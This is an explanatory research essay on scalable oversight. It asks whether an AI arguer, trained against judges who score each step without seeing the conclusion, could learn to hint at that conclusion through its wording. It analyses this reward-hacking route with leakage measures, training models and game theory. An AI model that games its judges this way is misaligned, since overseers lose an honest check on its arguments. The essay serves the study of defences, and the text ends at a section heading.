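# Can the wording of argument steps reveal the conclusion to a judge who is not shown it?

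## Judging an argument one step at a time, without its conclusion

AI systems now write arguments that the people relying on them cannot check from end to end, such as a long proof or a case for one medical treatment over another. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems whose work people could not produce or verify unaided. One family of proposals copies how mathematicians check proofs. Somebody splits the argument into small steps, and a different judge scores each one, seeing only that step. A person or model that judges this way is called a modular judge.

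Conclusion-blind judging is a stricter version in which the judge reads a step without learning which final conclusion it supports, so that liking or disliking the conclusion cannot affect the score. But the arguer, the person or trained model that writes the argument and earns a reward when judges call its steps sound, still chooses the words. If judges favor some conclusions over others, an arguer in training might learn to hint at its conclusion through the wording of each step, which would bring the bias back.

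### Claim trees and the weakest link

An argument split up like this is a tree. The root claim, at the top, is the one the arguer wants to establish. The subclaims below it support it, and each subclaim rests on further subclaims or on direct evidence such as quotations. A step is one claim and the items immediately below it. For every step, the judge estimates how likely the claim is to be true if the items below it are true.

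The weakest-link rule combines the judges' scores by counting the tree as sound only if every step passes. If c₁, …, cₙ are the judges' credences in the n steps and t is the pass mark, the tree passes when min(c₁, …, cₙ) > t. The rule suits arguments in which the root claim depends on every step, since one bad inference then leaves the claim unsupported. But it often rejects good arguments when they are long. If judges pass a good step 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a good argument of 20 steps passes only about 36% of the time.

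The arguer also chooses how to divide the argument into steps, and can use that choice to hide a flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this danger for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot find the flaw, even knowing that there is one. In the paper's proposed method, a "prover" splits the problem into subclaims, an "estimator" assigns a probability to each, and the prover uses those probabilities to choose which subclaim to break down next. The estimator can defeat an argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. This deals with steps that are too hard to check, but the prover still chooses how to word them.

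### Why hide the conclusion as well

The case for judging steps regardless of where they lead is older than the AI proposals. The essay *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* makes it with an example from algebra. One may infer 2x = 2y from x = y for any x and y, but one may not infer y = z from xy = xz. The second inference gives a true conclusion if x is 2 and both y and z are 3, but it can fail if x is 0. A judge who already knows that y and z are both 3 could easily accept the invalid step because its conclusion is true. The essay also argues that someone who would reject one very cold day as evidence against global warming should not accept one very hot day as evidence for it.

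The essay treats this evenhandedness as a virtue that some people have more of than others. Conclusion-blind judging tries to get the same result by procedure, because a judge who does not know which side a step is on has no side to favor. Whether judges actually score by the conclusion they believe is an empirical question for later, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a study of human debate judges, gives reason to worry about judges who see everything. In that study, 196 of the written explanations came from debates in which one side used an argument designed to exploit a bias, and judges sided with that debater in 121 of them (62%). That is moderately more than half, and it concerns bias in general rather than belief in a conclusion.

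Hiding the conclusion can make a judge miss errors, because a judge who knows that a conclusion is false knows that something in the argument must be wrong and is right to look harder. *Local Validity* itself gives an example that is awkward for blind judging. Lord Kelvin had several careful lines of reasoning to show that the Earth could not be as much as a hundred million years old, and all of them failed because nobody then knew about nuclear reactions. Blind judges of the period would presumably have passed every step. Still, the point of oversight is to get help with questions that the judge cannot answer, and on those questions the judge's opinion of the conclusion is a poor guide. Anyone with good independent grounds for doubting the conclusion can weigh them separately after the steps are scored.

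*Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is an early proposal for deliberately judging arguments this way. AI systems would build networks of small argument pieces, other systems would predict how human reviewers would rate each piece, and a scoring function would combine the predictions. Reviewers would judge each piece in isolation, preferably without knowing the topic. To test the whole arrangement, the post proposes asking the AI for its best argument for "x" and its best argument for "not x". If both can score high, a high score is only weak evidence for a conclusion.

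The check is good, but a leak would invalidate it in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose reviewers already believe "x" and can tell from the wording which side a piece is on. They will pass the pieces for "x" and fail the pieces for "not x". Only one side will score high, which satisfies the check, but the scores will reflect only what the reviewers already believed. The post describes a related risk, that the scoring function could also pass the check by favoring one conclusion outright. It suggests restricting the function to questions that don't ask which conclusion a piece reaches.

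### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The closest thing to a trial of modular judging with people is *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and two colleagues, which the non-profit research organization Ought published in January 2020. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a root claim about it, for instance that the film takes a progressive line on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then built a tree of arguments supporting the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, attached rebuttals, which could only be quotations from it. The judges never saw the review. Each gave a credence from 0% to 100% that the claim they were shown was true, given what was beneath it in the tree.

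Every tree came in three versions. At depth zero, the judge saw only the root claim. At depth one, the root claim had quotations for and against it. At depth two, there was a layer of subclaims between the root claim and the quotations, with quotations supporting each subclaim. Ought built 51 trees and analyzed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones, and they received 2,722 judgments in all. The depth-two versions had 207 steps in total, a little over four each.

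Without evidence, the judges did no better than chance. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of the 51. So any improvement at greater depth came from the arguments, not from prior knowledge of the films.

The researchers turned credences into verdicts by taking a chosen percentile of the judgments on each step, comparing it with a pass mark, and applying the weakest-link rule. Below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

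| Depth | Percentile | Pass mark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth two, the procedure accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought made this kind of tradeoff deliberately because it cared most about not accepting false claims.

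These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the percentile and the pass mark for each depth after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. Choosing settings this way can produce high precision even without evidence. At depth zero, where judges see none, precision is perfect because the chosen settings accept only two claims and both happen to be true. With the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, depth-two precision drops to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59, compared with an accuracy of 0.51 for rejecting every tree. The data also don't establish that depth two beats depth one.

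The main problem was that judges gave very different credences to the same step on the same evidence. They also tended to believe the claims. The average credence was above 50% for most steps, including steps whose claims the experts had written to be false. The judgments still distinguished false trees from true ones to some extent. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of its judgments, nine of the false trees had a step below 25%, compared with one of the true trees. But one erratic judge can change the result of a rule that depends on the single lowest step, and the fitted settings for depth two score each step by nearly the lowest judgment that anyone gave.

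Ought also reviewed the mistakes by hand, using the 25th percentile and the 50% mark. Nine false claims had been accepted. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that the evidence lacked something the claim needed, and in eight (mostly the same ones), the individual step was too complicated. One root claim held that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters rich kids angry at their parents, and "slumming brats." Remarks scattered through the review indicated that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression. Since rebuttals had to be quotations, the second expert could not point out that nothing in the evidence mentioned high school.

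Twelve true claims failed, often because their support was indirect. For example, a reviewer can spend a paragraph making a film sound good without saying so in any one sentence.

Some of the flaws Ought listed matter to anyone reusing the design. Its employees wrote the claims and the trees knowing the purpose of the experiment, and chose claims that suited a depth-two tree. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, which Ought called information contamination. The researchers tried to prevent this through scheduling, asked participants whether it had happened, and threw out the judgments of those who said yes. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, presented the work as a way to learn whether debate and similar schemes are viable. In a later comment on that post, the alignment writer Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive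 and could find no follow-up.

### How blind Ought's judges were

Ought set out to hide the other steps from the judge, not the conclusion. It could not hide the conclusion at the top of each tree, because a judge asked whether the subclaims establish the root claim has to read the root claim. The depth-one trees had only this step, so every judge of those trees saw the conclusion. In the depth-two trees, 49 of the 207 steps were top steps. In the other 158, the judge saw a subclaim and its quotations but was not told what the subclaim was meant to support.

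Whoever judges the last step of an argument has to see its conclusion, and no cleverer design avoids this. The argument-networks post describes the same problem with an argument for P = NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. Some piece of the network will usually have "P = NP" as its conclusion, and the most one can do is ask the reviewer whether it follows from the given premises, not whether it is true. The judge's beliefs about the conclusion can therefore still affect how they judge the last step, and hiding the conclusion can protect only the earlier steps. A longer argument has more of these, but an arguer could also move the doubtful reasoning into the last step, where a sympathetic judge will see it together with the conclusion.

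The other limit is that Ought's arguers were people who wrote a fixed set of trees and were not trained against the judges. They had no long run of scores from which to learn what wording judges favored, so we can't infer from the 2,722 judgments how thousands of rounds of such feedback would change the wording. No one asked the judges of the 158 steps to guess the root claim either, though that would have been an easy way to find out how much the steps revealed about it.

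Models have since replaced people in some of this work. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had an Anthropic chat model break a question into subquestions, answer each one in a fresh context without the original question, and then combine the answers. Accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions averaged 81.8%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 9.2 points with separate contexts, 21.3 points with ordinary reasoning, and 29.1 points when the model wrote and answered its subquestions in one continuous context. The smaller drop therefore came from the separate contexts, not from the question-and-answer format.

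Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected less bias as long as the subquestions did not contain the biasing features. But the model that writes the subquestions has read the original question, including the hint. Some of the remaining 9.2 points may have come from the subquestions, and some from the final step, where the model combines the answers. Again, nobody was rewarding the model for passing information across the separation.

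### Conclusion leakage, in wording and in content

Conclusion leakage is anything in a step that lets the judge guess the hidden conclusion better than chance. Some of it is wording leakage, which comes from how the arguer phrases the step. An editor could remove it without changing what the step claims. The rest is content leakage, which comes from the claim itself, so removing it means changing the argument.

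An invented example will serve. A town has closed 900 metres of its high street to cars for a trial year and must decide whether to make the closure permanent. An arguer in favor writes:

> The trial gave 900 metres of street to people on foot. Four shops in ten raised their sales. Buses ran three minutes faster, and ambulances took one minute longer.

An arguer against writes:

> The trial took 900 metres of street from drivers. Six shops in ten did not raise their sales. Ambulances took one minute longer, and buses ran three minutes faster.

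The two report the same facts, sentence by sentence. Suppose each sentence goes to a different judge, who knows that the subject is the high street but not which conclusion the argument supports.

| What differs | In the argument for | In the argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | street given to people on foot | street taken from drivers |
| Phrasing | four in ten raised their sales | six in ten did not |
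| Ordering | buses first, ambulances second | ambulances first, buses second |

Most readers would guess the side immediately from the framing and fairly often from the phrasing. The order of buses and ambulances is a weaker hint. All three are wording leakage, because a neutral editor could write that 40% of shops raised their sales and 60% did not without changing the argument.

The arguer in favor might instead leave out the ambulances and submit only "Buses ran three minutes faster." That sentence is plainly worded, but it still suggests an argument for the closure, since an opponent would have little reason to mention it. This is content leakage, and rewording can't remove it. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* describes a similar distinction in research on the news media between equivalence framing, which presents identical facts in different ways, and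 emphasis framing, which selects different facts that are equally true.

In one of Ought's trees, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the whole world despite a ban in China. One of the subclaims was that the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The judge of that subclaim had not seen the root claim, but could probably have come close to guessing it from the subclaim's content.

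Some figures, also invented, show how to separate wording leakage from content leakage. Suppose half the steps come from arguments for the closure and half from arguments against it, and judges who see one step each guess the side correctly 70% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the steps leak. An editor then rewrites every step neutrally, and accuracy falls to 60%. The ten points lost were wording leakage, and the ten points still above chance are content leakage. This split will be inaccurate if the editor misses a cue or alters a claim. It can also be unclear whether a cue belongs to the wording or the content. If the opponent had written that six shops in ten "failed" to raise their sales, the verb would imply that people expected them to, and one could argue over whether that is a choice of word or an extra claim.

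The shop sentence follows a well-known psychology experiment. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) asked students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team and to rate a player. Students who read that the player "made 40%" of his shots rated him 4.93 out of 10 on average, while those who read that he "missed 60%" rated him 3.42.

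Leong and colleagues favor information leakage over plain irrationality as the explanation. Speakers tend to mention whatever is high relative to what they expect, and listeners pick up on this. In earlier work that Leong and colleagues describe, people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" when it had started out full, and people who heard "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had. In the basketball study, a separate group who read "made" guessed that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, while those who read "missed" guessed 49%. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie define two descriptions as information-equivalent when a listener can draw no inference relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. Logically equivalent descriptions are not always information-equivalent. For example, "four in ten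 raised" and "six in ten did not" are logically equivalent, but a listener can still infer something about the speaker from which one they use.

An arguer's wording can leak the conclusion unintentionally. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* recounts an experiment by Wardlow Lane and colleagues in which speakers described shapes to a partner while keeping one shape hidden. The partner could earn extra points by guessing the hidden shape, and the speakers were told to prevent this. When the hidden shape was a large square and the visible one a smaller square, they were still very likely to say "the small square", although the partner could see only one square and didn't need the adjective. A completely neutral step may not exist, since every sentence uses some words and leaves out others. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reviewing the psychology of framing, call framing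 an unavoidable feature of communication. So we should expect some leakage even from arguers never trained against judges. It is still unclear how much training adds, and how much of the leakage could be removed by rewording steps, forcing them into a standard form or shuffling their order.

### No direct test so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an arguer against judges who can't see the conclusion and measures how well those judges can guess it. The experiment would need only ordinary components, namely arguments on both sides of a set of questions and a reward for steps the judges accept. Judges would guess which side each argument supports, using both the original steps and neutral rewrites, before training to set a baseline and again afterward.

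Existing studies of "blind" AI judges withhold something other than the conclusion. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the blind judge reads a model's output without the material that the output has to respect, such as the source text or the user's instructions. On a set of school mathematics problems, it sees every step of the worked solution and the final answer, but not the problem. A conclusion-blind judge must not see the final answer.

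## How much the wording of a step can reveal, and when training rewards it

Counting how often judges guess the right side gives a rough figure for leakage. Information theory gives a more exact one, and it separates wording from content even when a step leaks through both. Let C be the conclusion that an argument supports, M the meaning of one of its steps (what the step claims), and W the wording (the sentence the arguer chose for making that claim). Wording leakage is the conditional mutual information

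I(C; W | M) = H(C | M) − H(C | M, W).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". Entropy is one bit for a question with two equally likely answers and zero for a question whose answer is known. H(C | M) is the uncertainty about the conclusion that remains for someone who knows only what the step claims, and H(C | M, W) is what remains once they have also read the sentence. The first minus the second is how much information the wording adds about the conclusion.

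Content leakage is I(C; M), and content and wording leakage add up to the total: I(C; M, W) = I(C; M) + I(C; W | M). In the high-street example, judges were right 70% of the time with the original steps and 60% with neutral rewrites, so wording and content each added 10 percentage points to accuracy. If the judges were equally confident in every guess and well calibrated, the original steps carried 0.119 bits about the conclusion and the rewrites 0.029. The wording leakage was then 0.090 bits, about three times the content leakage, because the first few percentage points above chance correspond to very little information.

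Conditioning on M also catches hints that depend on the subject. The words "did not" reveal almost nothing on their own, but "six shops in ten did not raise their sales" sounds like an argument against the closure, while "six shops in ten did not lose customers" sounds like an argument for it.

The weak point of the definition is M, because someone has to decide which sentences mean the same thing. A looser standard counts more of the leakage as wording and less as content, but the total stays the same. For example, the hint in a verb like "failed" can count as either, depending on the standard.

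Researchers who study interpretable neural networks use the same formula for a similar problem. A concept bottleneck model answers in two stages. Given a photograph of a bird, it might first estimate features that a person would recognize, such as wing color, and then name the species from those estimates alone. But an estimate like 0.83 can carry more than the presence or absence of the feature, and the second stage can learn to use the surplus. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define this leakage as

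I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c the true features and ĉ the model's estimates of them. For arguments, the conclusion takes the place of y, the wording that of ĉ and the meaning that of c.

Their way of estimating the quantity also carries over. They train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from both c and ĉ, then subtract the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. (Log loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the right answer.) With arguments, the first classifier would read neutral rewrites, and the second would read both the rewrites and the originals. A poor first classifier makes leakage look larger, and a poor second one makes it look smaller. Makonnen and colleagues occasionally got negative estimates on synthetic data, even though the true quantity can't be negative, so a small measured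 leak could easily be noise.

### Information that a particular judge can use

Mutual information counts everything that an ideal reader with unlimited time could work out, but real judges have limited time and ability. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted coded messages. By the standard definition, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the code, but someone who can't break it can learn almost nothing from them.

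Usable information counts only what a given reader can extract. One first fixes a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. H_V(C | M) is then the lowest average log loss that any rule in V achieves when it predicts the conclusion from the meaning, and H_V(C | M, W) is the lowest when it also has the wording. The usable wording leakage is the difference between them:

I_V(W → C | M) = H_V(C | M) − H_V(C | M, W).

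If V contains every possible rule, this becomes the ordinary measure again.

The difference between ordinary mutual information and usable information matters for any defense that rewrites steps. By the data processing inequality, an editor who sees only the step cannot increase its mutual information with the conclusion by rewriting it. Rewriting can, however, increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no mutual information but makes the message readable. A rewording model might do something similar on a small scale by replacing a term that only one camp's specialists use with plain words that any judge associates with that camp. This is probably uncommon, but it is a reason to measure leakage on the reworded steps, with readers like the actual judges, rather than assume that rewording can only help.

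Even if people who check an arguer's steps guess the conclusion no better than chance, a model judge might do better. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) examined more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace where AI systems now help customers choose. A language model decided which products to select, and the study measured how well a second model could predict those decisions from the text of a listing. After the release of ChatGPT, listings carried 0.143 bits more information that the second model could use, over 40% of the largest increase possible. A study with human readers found little or no change in what they got from the text. The data are observational and concern a model's own decisions rather than a hidden conclusion, but they show that text can change in a way that matters to models and that people hardly notice.

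*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for hidden messages. It compares how much a text helps a reader who may know the code with how much it helps a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't, and calls the difference the steganographic gap. Wording can leak a conclusion to a judge without an agreed code if the judge habitually responds to certain phrasing. But the comparison still suggests how to choose an auditor, who should be at least as good as the judge at picking up hints and should have practised guessing conclusions from the steps.

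### One bit, in every step

A conclusion that is either for or against something contains at most one bit of information, so a choice between two synonyms is enough to convey it. It contains less when one side is more common. If 90% of arguments are for, the conclusion has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A question with a hundred possible conclusions has more to convey, but an arguer who wants to please a biased judge may need to convey only whether the judge will like the conclusion, which is again at most one bit. This makes leakage harder to stop than secret messages in general. If a rewording step cuts a text's hidden capacity from hundreds of bits to two or three, the text can no longer hide a password, but it can still reveal whether the conclusion is for or against.

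In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) studied speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. They defined partisanship as how easily an observer could infer a member's party from a single utterance. Partisanship stayed fairly low for more than a century, then rose sharply in the early 1990s. Their definition counts anything in an utterance that reveals the party, so it corresponds to conclusion leakage as a whole, not just to leakage through wording.

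Modular judging makes hinting harder for the arguer, because judges who each see one step can't pool their hints. Suppose each step contains an independent hint that is right 70% of the time. Someone who read five steps and followed the majority of the hints would be right 84% of the time, and someone who read 21 steps would be right 97% of the time. A judge who sees only one step would be right 70% of the time, however long the argument is. A hint in the third step doesn't help the judge of the seventh, so an arguer who wants to give every judge a hint has to repeat it in every step.

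Under the weakest-link rule, the arguer doesn't need to hint at the conclusion in every step. A hint that raises a step's score by 0.04 changes the verdict only if the step would otherwise fall just below the pass mark, such as one that would score 0.48 against a mark of 0.50. Hinting therefore helps the arguer most on doubtful steps, where an unbiased score matters most.

Repetition also helps an auditor, because a habit of wording that is barely visible in one sentence becomes obvious across all the steps of thousands of arguments. So a leak can be large enough to increase the arguer's reward and still be easy to find, if somebody looks for it.

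### A phrase that favors one side

Take two phrasings of the same claim, for instance that the trial "gave" a stretch of street to people on foot or "took" it from drivers. Suppose arguments for the closure use "gave" 70% of the time and arguments against it use "gave" 30% of the time, with "took" in the rest. The two sides are equally common and make the claim equally often, so the meaning reveals nothing and the uncertainty before reading the sentence is one bit. For a judge who reads "gave",

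P(for | "gave") = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

By symmetry, a judge who reads "took" is 70% sure of the opposite side. The remaining uncertainty is the same either way:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.360 + 0.521 = 0.881 bits.

The wording therefore carries 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits.

Suppose the judge likes the closure and unintentionally adds 0.2 times the probability of that conclusion to every step's score. The bonus is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 with no hint and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 with "gave", so the hint raises the score by 0.04. With "took", the bonus drops to 0.06.

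If a rewording model between the arguer and the judge swaps one phrase for the other 40% of the time, an argument for the closure reaches the judge with "gave" in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases, and an argument against it in 46%. The same calculation leaves 0.995 bits of uncertainty, so the wording carries about 0.005 bits. If the judge still reacts to the phrases as before, an arguer who writes "gave" gets the high bonus 60% of the time and the low one 40% of the time. The average bonus is 0.6 × 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.108, a gain of 0.008.

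| | Original wording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| "Gave" in arguments for | 70% | 54% |
| "Gave" in arguments against | 30% | 46% |
| Information about the conclusion | 0.119 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Arguer's average gain from "gave" | 0.04 | 0.008 |

The rewording removes 96% of the information but only 80% of the arguer's bonus. For weak hints, the number of bits shrinks with the square of the judge's shift in belief, while the bonus shrinks in proportion to the shift itself. Reporting only bits would therefore make the defense look much better than it is at reducing the bonus. Anwar and colleagues' generalization of usable information helps here because it replaces log loss with any payoff, such as accuracy or a score. In the example, the relevant payoff is the judge's score, because the arguer trains on it.

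A judge who knew about the rewording would be only 54% sure after reading "gave", and the arguer's average gain would fall below 0.002. Making the wording unreliable may therefore work better if judges are also told that it is unreliable.

### What training reinforces

We can write the score of a step as q(M) + λ P(liked | M, W), where q(M) is what the judge thinks of the claim M itself, P(liked | M, W) is the judge's probability, given the claim and its wording W, that the argument supports a conclusion the judge likes, and λ is the weight on that probability (0.2 in the example). If λ is zero, two wordings of the same claim earn the same score, so training doesn't reward adding a hint or removing one. An arguer that leaked the conclusion before training will therefore probably go on leaking it about as much.

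If λ is above zero, some wordings get a higher reward than others. The reward depends on what the judge guesses, not on what is true, so the arguer gains by hinting at whichever conclusion the judge likes, even if that conclusion is wrong or isn't the one being argued for.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for when training makes a feature of a model's responses more common. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem covers any feature of a response. They consider training that maximizes reward while penalizing departures from the starting model, with a number β for how strongly it favors reward. The feature becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the starting model's own responses, where r is the reward. When β is small, the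 condition reduces to responses with the feature receiving a higher average reward than responses without it.

For an arguer that starts out writing "gave" half the time, the bonus is 0.14 for "gave" and 0.06 for "took", a gap of 0.08. In the idealized model, the share of "gave" after training is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08β)), which is 69% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 50. The rewording model narrows the average gap to 0.016, so the arguer needs five times the pressure to reach the same shares (β = 50 and β = 250). Imperfect rewording therefore delays the drift toward "gave", but enough training can still produce it.

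In practice, the gap's small size may offer even less protection than this. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples several answers to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the answers differ only in the hint, a gap of 0.08 produces the same learning signal as a gap of 0.8. If they also differ in quality, those differences will usually outweigh the gap.

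Training can reinforce only what the arguer already does occasionally. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this by training a small language model with GRPO, with other models judging its answers to mathematics problems. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists of a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it, and called the product exposure. In all 12 main runs in which the model exploited a flaw, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's rate of wrong acceptance alone predicted the first pattern in only six of these runs.

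These patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model, and the researchers had to plant them in its training data to get any exploitation. Hints in ordinary wording are more common. People who argue for a closure already tend to write "gave", and a model that learned from their texts presumably does too. A hint adds far less to the score than an accepted bracket does, but it is much more common before training, so the experiment doesn't settle whether arguers would find hints sooner or later than brackets.

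Lyu and colleagues also found that the model exploited the judges only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. An arguer defending a weak claim is in a similar position, with few honest ways to score well. They report four runs in which a rule blocked one pattern and the model exploited another. Similarly, a ban on "gave" would still let an arguer hint at the conclusion with "opened up" or "returned".

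Training can also lower the measured leakage while making the judge easier to fool. The arguers in the earlier example write "gave" in 70% of arguments for the closure and 30% of arguments against it. If both are trained at β = 50 against an unchanging judge who likes the closure, the formula puts "gave" in 99% of arguments for and 96% of arguments against. The wording then carries about 0.009 bits, down from 0.119, because both sides nearly always use the phrase. But the judge still takes "gave" as a sign of the conclusion they like, so nearly every step gets the higher bonus, including those arguing against the closure.

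Judges who guessed the side of these steps would say "for" nearly every time and be right about half the time, which would look like no leakage. An experiment therefore needs to record what judges believe as well as how often they are right. It should also check whether the score changes when an editor changes the wording but keeps the meaning. In this example the two sides get almost equal score bonuses, so the result is more inflation than bias. Inflation is still a problem if it lifts unsound steps over the pass mark. The bias remains if the phrase comes naturally to only one side.

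### Judges who adapt and judges who don't

Economists have studied a similar situation, called cheap talk, since the early 1980s. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then acts. The message affects their payoffs only through that action. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper, shows that more information gets through when the sender and receiver have more similar preferences. For arguments, the sender's information is the conclusion, the message is the wording, and the action is the judge's score.

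*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) reviews two basic facts about such games. First, there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the messages and learns nothing, and the sender has no reason to make them informative. Second, if every type of sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way, the receiver takes only one action in any equilibrium. If two messages led to different actions, the senders of the less favorable one would switch to the other. In Sobel's example, job applicants can only talk about their ability. They all want the higher wage, so they all say whatever gets it, and employers end up paying everyone the same.

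Arguers who all want high scores are in the same position as the applicants. If "gave" scores higher than "took", arguers against the closure will start writing "gave" too. Once both sides write it equally often, a judge who has kept up with the change gives each side a 50% chance after reading it, and the bonus returns to 0.10. The judge still likes the closure as much as before, but the wording no longer reveals which arguments support it.

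A frozen judge, one whose scoring habits stay fixed while the arguer trains, never makes this correction. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) adds such receivers to the Crawford–Sobel model. The sender knows a number x and wants the receiver to act on x + b, where b is the sender's bias. Naive receivers believe the message, while strategic receivers work out what the sender is doing. If a share α of receivers are naive and messages have no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reports x + b/α. Strategic receivers subtract b/α and recover x. When everyone is naive, the sender reports x + b and gets the action it wanted. When only a quarter are naive, the sender reports x + 4b, and the naive receivers overshoot the sender's target.

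The formula doesn't apply to arguers, because they have no target to overshoot, but the lesson about mixed audiences might. Retraining only some judges could lead arguers to make their hints stronger, and the judges who still fall for the hints would be worse off.

Researchers often keep the judge fixed during training because this is simpler. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained against fixed judges raised their pass rates while their accuracy stayed flat. Conclusion-blind judging makes this slightly worse, since a judge who never finds out which conclusion a step supported can't notice when a phrase stops being a reliable sign of that conclusion. Whoever runs the training has to correct this, for instance by retraining the judge on steps known to be sound or unsound, which teaches the judge that the phrase doesn't predict soundness.

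Adaptation doesn't deal with content leakage in the same way. Anyone can write "gave", but an arguer against the closure who copies the step "Buses ran three minutes faster" uses up a step on a fact that helps the other side. In economic models of signaling, a message that disadvantages one kind of sender more than the other can stay informative even when the receiver is fully alert.

An arguer and a judge who adapts to it may also not settle into stable strategies. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyzes a sender that learns by trial and error, facing a receiver who always knows the sender's current strategy and responds as well as possible. When the sender wants somewhat higher actions than the receiver does, no outcome is stable. In the paper's simulations, the sender kept changing its language, but the messages stayed highly informative. That sender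 and receiver both want a higher action when x is higher, whereas arguers who only want high scores share no such interest with the judge. Experiments with other learning systems are closer to the classic prediction. In simulations that *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) cites, messages tended to become less informative as the sender's bias grew. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), cheap talk helped agents who cared about each other's rewards but not self-interested ones.

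Cycling would still be a problem for a judge that is retrained only occasionally, because the judge is frozen between updates and the arguer can use that time to find a phrase that works.

### When both are rewarded for the right answer

All of this assumes the arguer wants high scores whatever the truth is. Some training schemes instead reward the arguer and the judge together when the final verdict is correct, and the theory then predicts the opposite. Wolitzky (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that with common interests there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. Calvano and colleagues find that learning tends to approach this equilibrium even when the sender's messages start out meaningless. In their baseline version with shared interests, every stable outcome achieves at least 98% of the possible benefit.

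Suppose, again with invented numbers, that judges who work honestly from the steps reach the right verdict 60% of the time, and that the arguer knows the right answer 90% of the time. If the arguer writes "gave" when it thinks the closure is right and "took" when it doesn't, and the judges learn to score accordingly, they will be right 90% of the time. Both sides then get more reward, so training reinforces the habit in both. Retraining the judge therefore strengthens the hint here, whereas it weakens the hint when the arguer is rewarded only for a high score.

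The judges have stopped checking the argument and now score its steps according to the arguer's opinion. Because the hint is honest, this might look like an improvement to someone who only wants answers. But in the 10% of cases where the arguer is wrong, the judges will approve the bad steps along with the good ones. An overseer who wanted an independent check would do better to reward the judges for recognizing sound steps, whatever verdict they lead to.

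## Experiments on judges: do they score a step by the conclusion they expect?

An arguer gains from hinting at its conclusion only if judges give higher scores to steps that lead to a conclusion they like (λ > 0 in the scoring formula). Nobody seems to have measured λ for judges who have to guess the conclusion, but researchers have run many experiments on judges who can read it.

### Validity and believability

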